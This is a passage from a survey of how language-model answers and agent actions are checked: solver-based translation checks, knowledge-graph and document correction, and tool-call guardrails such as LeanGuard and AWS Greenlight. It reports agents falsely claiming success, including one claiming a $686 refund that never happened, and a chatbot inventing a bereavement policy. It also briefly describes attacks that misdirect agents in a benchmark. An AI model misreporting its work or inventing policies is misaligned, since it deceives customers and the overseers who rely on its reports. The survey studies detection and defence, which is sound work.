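The solver cannot detect a mistranslation, because a wrong formula is as well-formed as a right one. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) shows this for mathematics, where language models translate statements into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It reviewed 145 rejected translations from seven systems and confirmed 132 as translation errors. Many were plain failures, such as statements that are true for any numbers. According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), language models may also cover only the common cases or leave out part of a sentence.

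A small audit gives some idea of how many mistranslations get past a solver. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) compared formulas with the text by hand for 50 reasoning steps that had passed a solver's check. It classed 46 of the translations as faithful. Three others stated more than the text did, which does not by itself make a wrong claim pass. The last misused a symbol and may have produced a misleading pass. With so few cases, the true share of faithful translations could be from about 81% to 97%.

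*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to test a translation into logic without having a correct one to compare it with. A language model translates a rule into logic. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and in a third call it translates that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the first and last formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If it finds one, a language model finds the first step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones, up to three times.

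They tried this on rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes. These are the shares of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent:

| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (150) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife (77) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife (76) | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

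GPT-5.2 gained less from repair because it almost always attributed errors to the first translation. When Claude located the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the shares rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

Many of the repairs did not change the original formula, which is the one a validator would use. Claude placed the error in the first step in only 25% of its traffic diagnoses and 32% of its wildlife diagnoses. In the other cases, the system repaired the English version or the second formula. Those repairs reduced false alarms by correcting the test, so the first row of the table does not show that correct translations doubled.

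Amrollahi and colleagues also had a smaller language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, it labeled the two texts unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the equivalence test as for rules that passed. It gave one of these labels to about 16% of the rules that passed, but the smaller model is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the test results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor faults. In this small sample, passing the test was fairly good evidence that a formula was faithful, but most failures were false alarms.

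Only the first step uses the original rule, so the test can miss errors made there. Suppose that step drops the airline's seven-day condition. The back-translation is then "a full refund if the passenger cancels within 24 hours", which accurately reflects the incomplete formula. The last step turns this into the same incomplete formula, and the solver confirms that the two are equivalent. The better the last two steps work, the more reliably such an error passes. The test still has some value, probably because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. Rules with exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depend on another quantity were among those that no method could repair, and refund policies contain many such rules.

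Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, report results that fit this explanation. They changed one detail in correct formulas and tested whether several methods detected the change. On the simple sentences of the ProofWriter benchmark, a round trip accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the wrong ones. On longer sentences, it rejected 99% of the wrong formulas but accepted fewer than 1% of the correct ones. Presumably, the small models they used could translate a simple formula there and back, preserving any errors, but garbled long formulas whether they were right or wrong. Large models should do better on long sentences, but that would not help them detect an error in the first step.

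Clark and Katz's method compares the formula with the original sentence. A hand-built grammar of English derives the sentence's possible readings, and a solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. The method approves a formula that matches a reading and rejects one only if a complete search finds no match. Otherwise it gives no verdict. It classified every altered and unaltered formula correctly in three sets of tests, and agreed with the reference labels on at least 99.7% of translations by language models.

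The method is accurate but has limited coverage, because it handles only simple, controlled English. When Clark and Katz required approval for every sentence in a reasoning problem, the system answered only 26% to 70% of the questions in three benchmarks, though all its answers were correct. The method can also approve a reading that the grammar allows but nobody intends, such as "no fare is refundable" as a translation of "some fare is not refundable". A company could write its policies in simpler English to suit such a checker, but it cannot ask its customers to write that way.

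### Can a language model do the judging?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that even a strong language model cannot certify an answer by reading the policy and judging the answer directly, although this would avoid the error-prone translation step. The model's accuracy is an average over many cases. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its verdict on a particular refund doesn't show whether this is the one case in a thousand that it gets wrong. Having a model check its own work doesn't solve the problem, because the check is prone to the same errors as the original answer. A symbolic checker tests each case against the rules themselves. Kong and colleagues limit the argument to problems with hard rules that someone can specify, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one and mistakes have serious consequences.

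Kong and colleagues draw their main evidence from Sudoku. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles that started with fewer digits. Another network, AKOrN, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles after generating 4,096 attempts at each one. A conventional program can check a finished grid in under a microsecond and makes no mistakes. Kong and colleagues also cite a score of 33% for GPT-5 on a set of difficult Sudoku variants.

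These results are less relevant to guardrails than they look, because they measure how well neural networks solve puzzles. A judge only has to assess a finished answer, which Kong and colleagues describe as the easier task. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. However, the argument about averages and single cases does not depend on the scores, because even a judge that errs once in a million cases gives no proof in any single case.

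The argument is harder to sustain when a problem must first be translated into formal terms. A Sudoku grid is already formal, so the checker works directly on what the user wants checked. Kong and colleagues discuss an exception, NeurASP, in which a neural network reads the digits from images and a solver then completes the puzzle. NeurASP satisfied the rules every time "given perceived inputs", but if the network reads a 7 as a 1, the solver correctly completes the wrong puzzle. Similarly, a validator that mistranslates a refund policy can correctly check an answer against the wrong rules.

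Kong and colleagues list wrong translations among the ways language models misuse solvers, along with not calling the solver and ignoring its result. Their remedy is to require every answer to pass the check before it reaches the user. This prevents a model from skipping or overruling the solver, but it does not address wrong translations.

They also respond to the suggestion that autoformalization makes a symbolic checker unnecessary. They argue that a language model that translates text for a sound checker is part of the system that proposes answers, and that the guarantee holds because every accepted answer has passed the checker. They cite a system that proved 95% of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark, with Lean checking every step. But miniF2F's problems are already stated in Lean, so no translation error can lead the system to prove the wrong theorem. A written policy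 must first be translated into formulas by a learned system. The guarantee covers the formulas but not the translation, which has only an average accuracy.

Kong and colleagues are correct that a learned judge cannot certify an answer. Automated Reasoning checks cannot certify one either, because its solver depends on a learned translator, so the whole process from question to verdict is only usually right.

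Still, the solver cannot make the error that the two Claude models made when they dismissed the park's credits without doing the sum. A person can also check part of the translation by reading and correcting the policy model before any customer relies on it. A learned judge interprets the policy afresh for every answer, so nobody can review those interpretations in advance. But the judge does not need a variable for everything that might come up, so it could flag the fake doctor's note even if nobody had thought of fake notes when they wrote the rules.

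## How is an answer checked against trusted data and corrected?

A logic validator takes the facts in a conversation as given. Knowledge-based correction tests whether they are true by checking the answer against trusted data, which can be a knowledge graph or a set of documents.

### One wrong birthday

*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a question about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. ChatGPT correctly named the father as Nicolas Chopin, but added that "he was born on June 17, 1771". Wikidata, a free, volunteer-maintained knowledge graph, lists his date of birth as 15 April 1771.

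First, a language model splits the answer into claims that are each true or false on their own, such as that Nicolas Chopin was Frédéric's father and that Nicolas was born on 17 June 1771. To write the second claim, the model has to replace "he" with a name. Guan and colleagues found that their model sometimes left too many pronouns in the claims. If a later step takes "he" to mean Frédéric, it will compare the date with the wrong person's birthday and may replace one wrong date with another. The splitting step also has to set aside claims that the reference cannot settle. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) labelled each claim as either a guideline fact or a fact about the patient, because no guideline contains a particular patient's age.

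Entity matching then finds the database entry for each person or thing in the claim. Frédéric Chopin is Q1268 in Wikidata, but the program must find the entry for his father, not his own or another Chopin's. One thing can also have several names. Saha (2025), in *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs*, built a small corrector that required names to match exactly. It wrongly flagged the statement that the Statue of Liberty is in "NYC" because the record had "New York City". Guan and colleagues' model also matched too much, treating common words such as "films" and "apple" as entities, and each of these brought in many useless records. On one set of test questions, its entity matching had a recall of 60% and a precision of 45%.

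Retrieval collects the records linked to the matched entry. A well-known person can have hundreds, so a language model reads them in batches and selects the ones relevant to the claim. Collecting more records made the selection more likely to include the right one, but it also let in more irrelevant ones. If the model overlooks the date of birth, the wrong birthday goes unchecked. When the trusted data consists of documents, a search component finds the relevant passages. Masimov and colleagues retrieved the five best-matching guideline passages for each claim.

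The program can now compare the claim with the record. They give different dates of birth, and a person has only one, so the record contradicts the claim. Ordinary code could compare two dates without error, but Guan and colleagues used a language model, which can handle any kind of claim and also suggests a revision. However, such a model may mistake a merely related record, such as the date of a baptism, for a contradiction.

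Finally, a language model edits the answer. Ideally it changes only "June 17" to "April 15", but an edit can introduce a new error when one sentence depends on another. Guan and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. ChatGPT answered that he died in Moscow and that "it is the capital of the Central Federal District". The first statement was wrong, since Shevelev died in Rome, but the second was true of Moscow. The correction replaced Moscow with Rome and kept the second sentence, which became false because "it" now meant Rome. A second round found this error and corrected the region to Lazio.

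Guan and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in a sample of 100 cases and found most of them in entity matching and record selection, the steps before the program compares anything. The comparison and editing steps were more reliable.

### Correction with a knowledge graph

Guan and colleagues called their method knowledge graph-based retrofitting. It looks up the entities in the draft answer, whereas earlier systems looked up only those in the user's question. The Chopin question does not mention Nicolas, so a lookup based on the question could miss his date of birth.

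They tested it on 50 questions from each of three collections. Simple Question needs one fact per question, while Mintaka and HotpotQA need several. These are the shares of questions that ChatGPT answered exactly right:

| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.0% | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 10.0% | 53.1% | 24.5% |
| Answer corrected with web pages | 12.0% | 51.0% | 30.6% |
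| Graph facts supplied before answering | 54.0% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| Answer corrected with graph facts | 58.0% | 53.1% | 32.7% |

Access to the graph clearly helped on Simple Question. The evidence that it helps more after the answer than before is much weaker, because the last two rows differ by only two or three questions, each worth two percentage points. On Mintaka, telling the model to reason step by step did just as well as retrofitting. The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

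One advantage of a reliable graph over web search was that most corrections came in the first round and further rounds changed little. Answers checked against web pages tended to get worse over several rounds, because each search could return different evidence and lead the model to revise a correct claim.

Saha's corrector is a more recent and much simpler version. It uses fixed patterns to find statements such as "X is located in Y", looks up X in a small hand-built graph, and replaces Y if the record differs. Saha tried it on 20 prompts with DistilGPT-2, a small, old language model. The program corrected all seven wrong outputs, though one replacement made the sentence slightly awkward. This shows that direct replacement works when the sentence is simple and the graph has the right record, but not how often those conditions hold.

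In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) study a case that comparing single records does not settle. The language models in their study answer a question by choosing one or more nodes (entries) from a knowledge graph. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and chooses Sydney instead of Canberra, it has named a real city in Australia, and the error lies in how that city relates to the question.

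KG-Guard looks for this kind of error in the part of the graph selected by the retrieval step. It marks the nodes that the question mentions and the nodes that the model chose. It then adds a node for the question and connects it to the nodes mentioned. A small neural network passes information along the connections, so that the numbers representing each node reflect its surroundings. Canberra and Sydney have different types of link to Australia, and the network can learn to use such differences. A classifier then scores how likely each chosen node is to be wrong. The operator compares this score with a threshold, so KG-Guard is not a hard constraint even though it works on structured facts.

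On three collections of questions, KG-Guard reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82.0, 87.4 and 84.3 out of 100. These scores somewhat overstate how well it detects errors, because so many answers in the test data were wrong that flagging every answer would have scored 65.9, 83.5 and 83.5. A measure that does not depend on the threshold shows a larger gap on the second collection, with 94.2 for KG-Guard and 71.7 for flagging every answer. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge for comparison, flagged nodes less readily. On the first collection, 85.3% of the nodes it flagged were wrong, but it caught only 45.3% of the wrong ones.

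For correction, the system sends the names of the flagged nodes back to the answering model and asks it to revise its answer, for up to five rounds. With Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, this raised the share of exactly right answers on all three collections:

| Collection | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 51.1% | 68.8% |
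| PUGG (Polish) | 45.3% | 62.3% |

The first round brought most of the gain, and a substantial share of the questions still had a flagged answer after the fifth. KG-Guard makes the model choose again from the same part of the graph, whereas Saha's program supplies the right fact. The model therefore cannot find an answer that retrieval left out.

KG-Guard also has to learn from answers labelled as right or wrong, and Sawczyn and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and retrieval method. Benchmark questions come with the right answers, but an airline would have to produce its own labels. A better model would also make fewer errors, so the gains from correction would probably be smaller.

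### Correction with documents

A document has no ready-made record to compare with a claim, so the usual tool is an entailment check, also called natural language inference. A trained classifier takes a passage and a claim and predicts whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. These results resemble the solver's "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable", but the classifier estimates them from the wording rather than proving them.

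Microsoft's documentation page *Groundedness detection* gives an example in which the source is "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.2", but the model's summary names v2.1 as the latest product, contradicting the source. If the summary had added that SuperWidget costs $40, the source would neither support nor contradict that claim, because it includes no price.

Checkers can test whole sentences or smaller parts. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) describes a system that tests each sentence as a whole, then tests the names and other details in the sentences that passed. Checking smaller parts can also help with correction. In an experiment in *FactSelfCheck* (2025), a model revised texts that contained many errors. When the model had no information about the errors, 23% of the sentences in the revised texts were factual.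 The share was 25% when the model was told which sentences were doubtful and 31% when it was told which individual facts were doubtful. Even with the doubtful facts identified, 64% of the sentences were not factual.

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft ran in its own products. The system combines an entailment classifier, a search for names missing from the source, and a model that marks individual doubtful words. Another program merges their results into one score. If the score is too high, GPT-4 rewrites the text and the system checks it again. In a month of live use, the system flagged 3.2% of outputs. Users lost the full 3.2% when the system could only block outputs, but rewriting reduced this to 0.58%.

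Microsoft has offered a correction feature to outside customers since September 2024. According to its launch post, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), the customer supplies the source documents and turns the feature on. When the detector flags a sentence, a language model compares it with the source. If the source has related content, the model rewrites the sentence to match, for example by changing "v2.1" to "v2.2". If the source has no related content, the system may delete the sentence. The correction happens before the user sees the answer.

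Because the rewriting model checks the source again, it may leave a wrongly flagged sentence mostly unchanged. The rewriter in the 2023 entailment system instead strictly follows the detector's findings and focuses on keeping the text fluent, so it changes or deletes text that was flagged by mistake.

In November 2026, Microsoft was still advertising that it could detect and correct hallucinations, now as part of its Foundry Safety product. The documentation lists correction as a preview feature and English as the only supported language. A December 2025 version of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* set a maximum of 55,000 characters for the sources and 7,500 for the text to be checked. A long contract would exceed the source limit, so the operator would have to choose which parts to send.

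### What a missing record shows

If Wikidata had no date of birth for Nicolas Chopin, the checker would have no evidence for or against the birthday. Volunteers add facts to Wikidata gradually, so a missing fact usually means only that nobody has entered it. Treating missing facts as unknown is called the open-world assumption.

Saha's program leaves a claim unchanged when the knowledge graph has no record to check it against. When Saha removed a quarter of the records, including the Eiffel Tower's location, the program left "The Eiffel Tower is located in London" unchanged. It missed the error but didn't introduce a new one. A program that flagged every claim without a record would have caught this error, but it would also have flagged every true statement about things the graph does not cover.

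The closed-world assumption treats any fact missing from the database as false. This is reasonable when a fact becomes true by being recorded, as with the package registries, or when a company's procedure captures every fact of the relevant type. If an airline records every ticket it sells, a missing ticket number is good evidence that the airline sold no such ticket. The same database may have meal requests only from passengers who used the website, so a missing request would not prove that the passenger made none. An operator therefore has to judge completeness separately for each type of fact and for the period the data cover.

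The same question can arise when a record does exist. A different value in the record contradicts a claim only if the record lists every correct value. A single date of birth meets this condition because a person has only one, but many relations allow several values. Saha's graph places Mount Everest in Nepal, so the program changed "India" to "Nepal". The mountain is on the border between Nepal and China, but the program would presumably also change "China" to "Nepal", even though both are correct.

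Claims that use words such as "latest", "only" or "no" must also be checked against complete data. A release note can prove that SuperWidget v2.2 exists, but a checker needs the full list of releases to confirm that v2.2 is the latest version. Similarly, it needs the whole timetable to confirm that an airline has no flights to Porto on Sundays.

Document checkers often rely on an unstated closed-world assumption, treating whatever the source omits as false. The faster mode of Microsoft's service returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", so it can give the same label to an invented price and a true price that the source omits. The assumption suits summaries, which should add nothing to their source, but it can lead a customer service chatbot to delete a correct answer because someone left a page out of the source.

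### Truer, or only closer to the source?

Correcting an answer makes it more accurate only if the source is right on that point and the correction keeps the source's meaning. In another example from Microsoft's documentation, the correction loses part of that meaning. A chatbot gives the current interest rate as 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The figure now matches the source, but without the date, someone who reads the answer later can't tell how old the rate is.

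According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft stressed at the launch that its correction feature improves agreement with the source but does not guarantee accuracy. The article also mentions early data in which, at best, 0.1% to 1% of the inconsistencies remained after correction, but it does not describe the test. The figure covers only the kinds of inconsistency that the feature targets, so it cannot show that 99% of corrected answers are true.

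On some tests, a higher score may show only that answers agree more often with the knowledge graph, not that more of them are true. The correct answers in WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions come from Freebase, the knowledge graph that KG-Guard searches, so an answer that agrees with Freebase is likely to count as correct even if Freebase is wrong. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia articles and does not depend on a particular knowledge graph, so Guan and colleagues' gain there is better evidence that correction made the answers truer. However, that gain, from 18.4% to 32.7%, amounts to only about seven questions out of 50.

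### Errors fixed and errors added

The results for retrofitting and KG-Guard are net scores. If correction fixes ten answers and spoils four, the score rises by six, the same as if it had fixed six and spoiled none. An operator whose model is already fairly accurate needs to know how many answers were fixed and how many were spoiled, because most of the model's answers are already correct and correction can only leave them alone or spoil them.

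Wang and colleagues ran their system on 630 bullet points from summaries, and it flagged 25. A human reviewer found that 15 of these contained hallucinations and that the rewriting had fixed ten of the 15. The other ten flagged points were correct, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether the rewriting left them intact, so it may have spoiled as many points as it fixed. Microsoft's documentation for the feature it sells does not report how many hallucinations the rewriting fixes or how many correct statements it spoils.

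Masimov and colleagues give the most detailed account. They wrote 160 questions about heart disease and had GPT-5.4 answer them from memory. A smaller and older model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. The system rewrote the claims that the checker rejected and checked the new version. They ran this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, then audited by hand all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on the first pass:

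| What the audit found | Rejected claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| Difference between sources | 50 | 8% |
| Difference between guideline versions | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the rejected claims were real hallucinations, so counting every rejection as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the reported number of errors. In the last two groups, rewriting brings the answer closer to the chosen guideline but doesn't correct a made-up claim. A doctor may still want this, for example if the model gave a threshold from an older edition.

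The rewriting ended with no rejected claims in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search method. The final answers contained 76 rejected claims in total, 27 of which the checker had wrongly rejected. Of the 49 real errors, correction had introduced 17, or 35%.

Correction still did far more good than harm. Masimov and colleagues estimate that it reduced hallucinated content to roughly a tenth, and genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%. The harm may exceed 17 errors, because that count appears to cover only errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end, and so would leave out any bad rewrite that passed the check. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts, and the results suggested that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

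The checker was the weakest part of the system. A second model that judged 906 of the same decisions agreed with it only 74% of the time. A stronger checker would probably send fewer correct claims for rewriting. But Masimov and colleagues' results come from one medical field and one main checker, so they do not show how much damage a better checker would prevent.

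## What can be checked when the model acts instead of answering?

Companies also let language models act by giving them tools such as "look up booking" or "issue refund". An agent is a model that calls such tools, reads the results and chooses the next call until it stops.

Agents hallucinate in three main ways. They may fill in a booking number that doesn't exist or an amount nobody mentioned. They may also follow a policy the company never had. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a traveller he could pay full price and get part of it back later as a bereavement discount (PYMNTS, *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations*). The chatbot was wrong, but the traveller sued and won. An agent with access to payments could have sent the money as well as promising it. Finally, agents may report success after failing. In an example from Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing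 to Silent Failure*, an airline agent told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, although the database had no record of this.

### One refund call

A tool call is easier to check than a sentence because it already has a name, fields and values. Suppose the customer who bought a ticket last night for a flight in five days asks the airline's agent for a refund, and the agent produces this call:

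`issue_refund(booking: "QX7T2M", amount: 89, pay_to: "original card")`

A program can stop the call before it reaches the payment system and compare it with the airline's own records:

| What the program checks | Where it finds the facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists and the fields have the right types | Tool definition | Pass |
| The booking exists | Reservation system | Pass |
| The booking belongs to this customer | Login and reservation system | Pass |
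| The amount is no more than the fare | Payment record | Pass |
| The customer confirmed this refund | Confirmation screen | Pass |
| The airline has not already refunded the booking | Log of earlier calls | Pass |
| The purchase was at most 24 hours ago | Reservation system and clock | Pass (14 hours) |
| Departure is at least seven days away | Reservation system and clock | Fail (five days) |

The program refuses the call. No language model has to translate the conversation into logic, and a date the customer has misremembered makes no difference. An invented booking number would fail the second check, or the third if it belonged to someone else.

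The checks can still miss a wrong choice among valid options. If the customer has two refundable bookings and the agent picks the wrong one, every comparison with the records passes. The customer can catch the mistake only if the confirmation screen shows which flight the refund is for.

Checking an agent's calls also doesn't check what it says. Air Canada's chatbot caused harm by making a promise, so a check on refund calls would not have prevented it. AWS sells separate products for checking answers and controlling actions, and presents them as suited to successive stages of a start-up's growth. But an agent that issues refunds still talks to customers, so a company at the second stage needs both kinds of check.

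### LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, written in the proof language Lean, for an agent's tool calls. The agent makes its calls as usual, and LeanGuard intercepts each one and treats it as untrusted. It derives the facts needed to apply the policy from a snapshot of the company's records, so neither the agent's statement that a customer has agreed nor text returned by a tool counts as evidence. A customer's confirmation can be used only once, only for the exact action shown, and only while the relevant records stay the same.

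A policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, it meets every applicable requirement, no prohibition applies, and the rules evaluate without error. The last condition matters when data are missing. For example, a rule may require that no earlier refund exists, but the record may lack the refund field. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and refuses the call, rather than assuming there was no refund and allowing it.

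Rules can also depend on earlier calls. The airline could require the agent to look up a booking before changing it, or allow only one refund per booking. LeanGuard records an allowed call before the tool runs, so if the payment system times out, the agent cannot retry a one-time refund while it is unknown whether the first attempt succeeded.

Lean checks LeanGuard's proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so during use LeanGuard only has to evaluate the rules for each call. Sankar and colleagues defined the policy language's meaning separately from the program that evaluates the rules, using a Lean library for temporal logic, the logic of statements about order in time. They then proved that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the definition does. The library's operators refer to later events, so the proof lists events from newest to oldest, which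 turns "at some earlier point" into "eventually".

The tests used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model drafted 45 rules from the benchmark's written policies, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand. Five fairly small models from the Qwen family each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions:

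| | No guardrail | LeanGuard, refusal only | LeanGuard, refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a forbidden call took effect | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs flagged by a model judge for breaking the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros are guaranteed because the test counts violations of the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. The 2.0% is a minimum, since the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had confirmed the unguarded calls. The judge's figures cover the whole written policy, including parts that the Lean rules leave out, but the judge made mistakes. In one group of cases, it flagged 18 phone roaming activations that LeanGuard had correctly allowed because the records showed the customer's line was abroad.

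The drop in completed tasks was statistically significant when LeanGuard only refused calls, but not when it also gave feedback. The drop was larger than average in the shop tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback. This may be partly due to a shop rule limiting how often an agent may modify an order, which was stricter than the benchmark's policy and contributed to 158 of the 1,702 stopped calls across all tasks. Another 72 stops came from faults in the software that connects LeanGuard to the benchmark, so not every refusal reflected a mistake by the agent.

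### Repairing a refused call

LeanGuard's feedback identifies the rule that the call broke and includes a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation. The agent then has to correct the call on its own. Feedback raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents could not have corrected many of the others, because the policy prohibited those actions in any form.

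Sankar and colleagues also tested repairing calls without the language model. A program tries a limited set of changes to the call's values, and each change must preserve the customer's intent under rules set in advance. The program returns a changed call only with a proof that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70, the program can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount.

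Of 1,613 refusals under the policy, 252 resulted from values that such a change might fix. The program found a provably allowed change for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search only after the tests ended, so no agent received a repaired call. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself. Sixteen of those tasks succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66. The repairs therefore often matched what the task needed, but the proof shows only that the policy allows them.

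### What the guarantee depends on

LeanGuard guarantees that an agent cannot carry out a call that the Lean policy forbids. This guarantee holds only if the connecting software passes on the company's records accurately, every call that matters goes through LeanGuard, and the policy matches what the company wants.

LeanGuard also relies on something else to establish that the customer agreed. It proves only that a confirmation exists and has not been used before. In the tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

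In a second benchmark, attackers try to misdirect agents. Under a very strict policy, LeanGuard let the agents read records but withheld the approvals they needed to change anything, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Attacks still succeeded in 289 runs, even though LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record in any of them. The harm was in what the agents wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false claim about company policy, which checking calls did not catch.

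### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, a commercial service that went into preview in December 2026, applies similar ideas. In its launch announcement, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS presents it as a way to keep agents within set boundaries by mathematical proof, so that companies can let them work unsupervised.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) describes how Greenlight turns written rules into enforceable ones. A language model drafts rules from material such as a company's manuals, security standards and records of what its agents have done. Greenlight translates these into formal logic, and a solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for any sequence that would break a rule. Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) reports that the service also looks for gaps and conflicts between rules and for risky combinations of access.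 For instance, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could leak the records, even if each permission looks harmless by itself.

The finished rules go to a gateway, a program that all the agent's tool calls must pass through. It checks each call and refuses any tool or network address that the company has not explicitly approved. The agent cannot see or change the rules. If a new situation arises, Greenlight can propose a better rule for the company's staff to review.

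Before Greenlight, AWS already had a gateway, AgentCore Policy, that blocks every call except those a written policy permits. According to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, Greenlight adds three things: the solver examines sequences of calls before the rules take effect, the rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and the service finds permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

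AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for the service by calculating that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that none can be undone. The same arithmetic applies to a gateway that wrongly refuses one call in a thousand.

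Greenlight's proofs have limits much like LeanGuard's, and Dickson points out that AWS openly documents them. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. The permission check applies to the gateway the company specifies and doesn't prove that the agent has no other route. Some questions have no conclusive result.

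As with AWS's answer checks, the solver cannot check whether the rules are the right ones. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, notes that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

### When the agent reports success

Advani calls it "false success" when an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. The study covers 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of these, or 36%. That share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

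The share of failures that were false successes also varied by setting. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This check might be why the agents made fewer false claims there, but Advani cautions that one such setting, with 15 cases, cannot establish the cause.

Advani assigned these labels by searching the agents' closing messages for typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so their messages don't need to be interpreted. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded outcome, the agents marked 75.8% as successes. That figure comes from older models and leaves out agents that stopped without recording anything.

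Advani then trained a simple classifier to recognise false success from the words and two-word phrases in a run, and compared it with language models acting as judges. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13%. Half of the runs that the classifier flagged were false alarms. In 1,000 runs that all looked successful, about 70 would be false successes, and the classifier would flag 50 of them along with 50 genuine successes.

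The gap between 72% and 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage. Advani's figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch little more than a fifth of the false successes when they make up 45% of runs. A fairer measure is how often a method rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. The classifier did this 83% of the time and the best judge 64%, while guessing would score 50%.

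The judge models tended to accept confident closing messages as true, and giving them the full task specification did not help. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The classifier learns how agents in one setting typically write, so its score fell to about 67% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. It is better suited to choosing runs for a person to review than to deciding whether a refund went through.

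### Why checking every call is not enough

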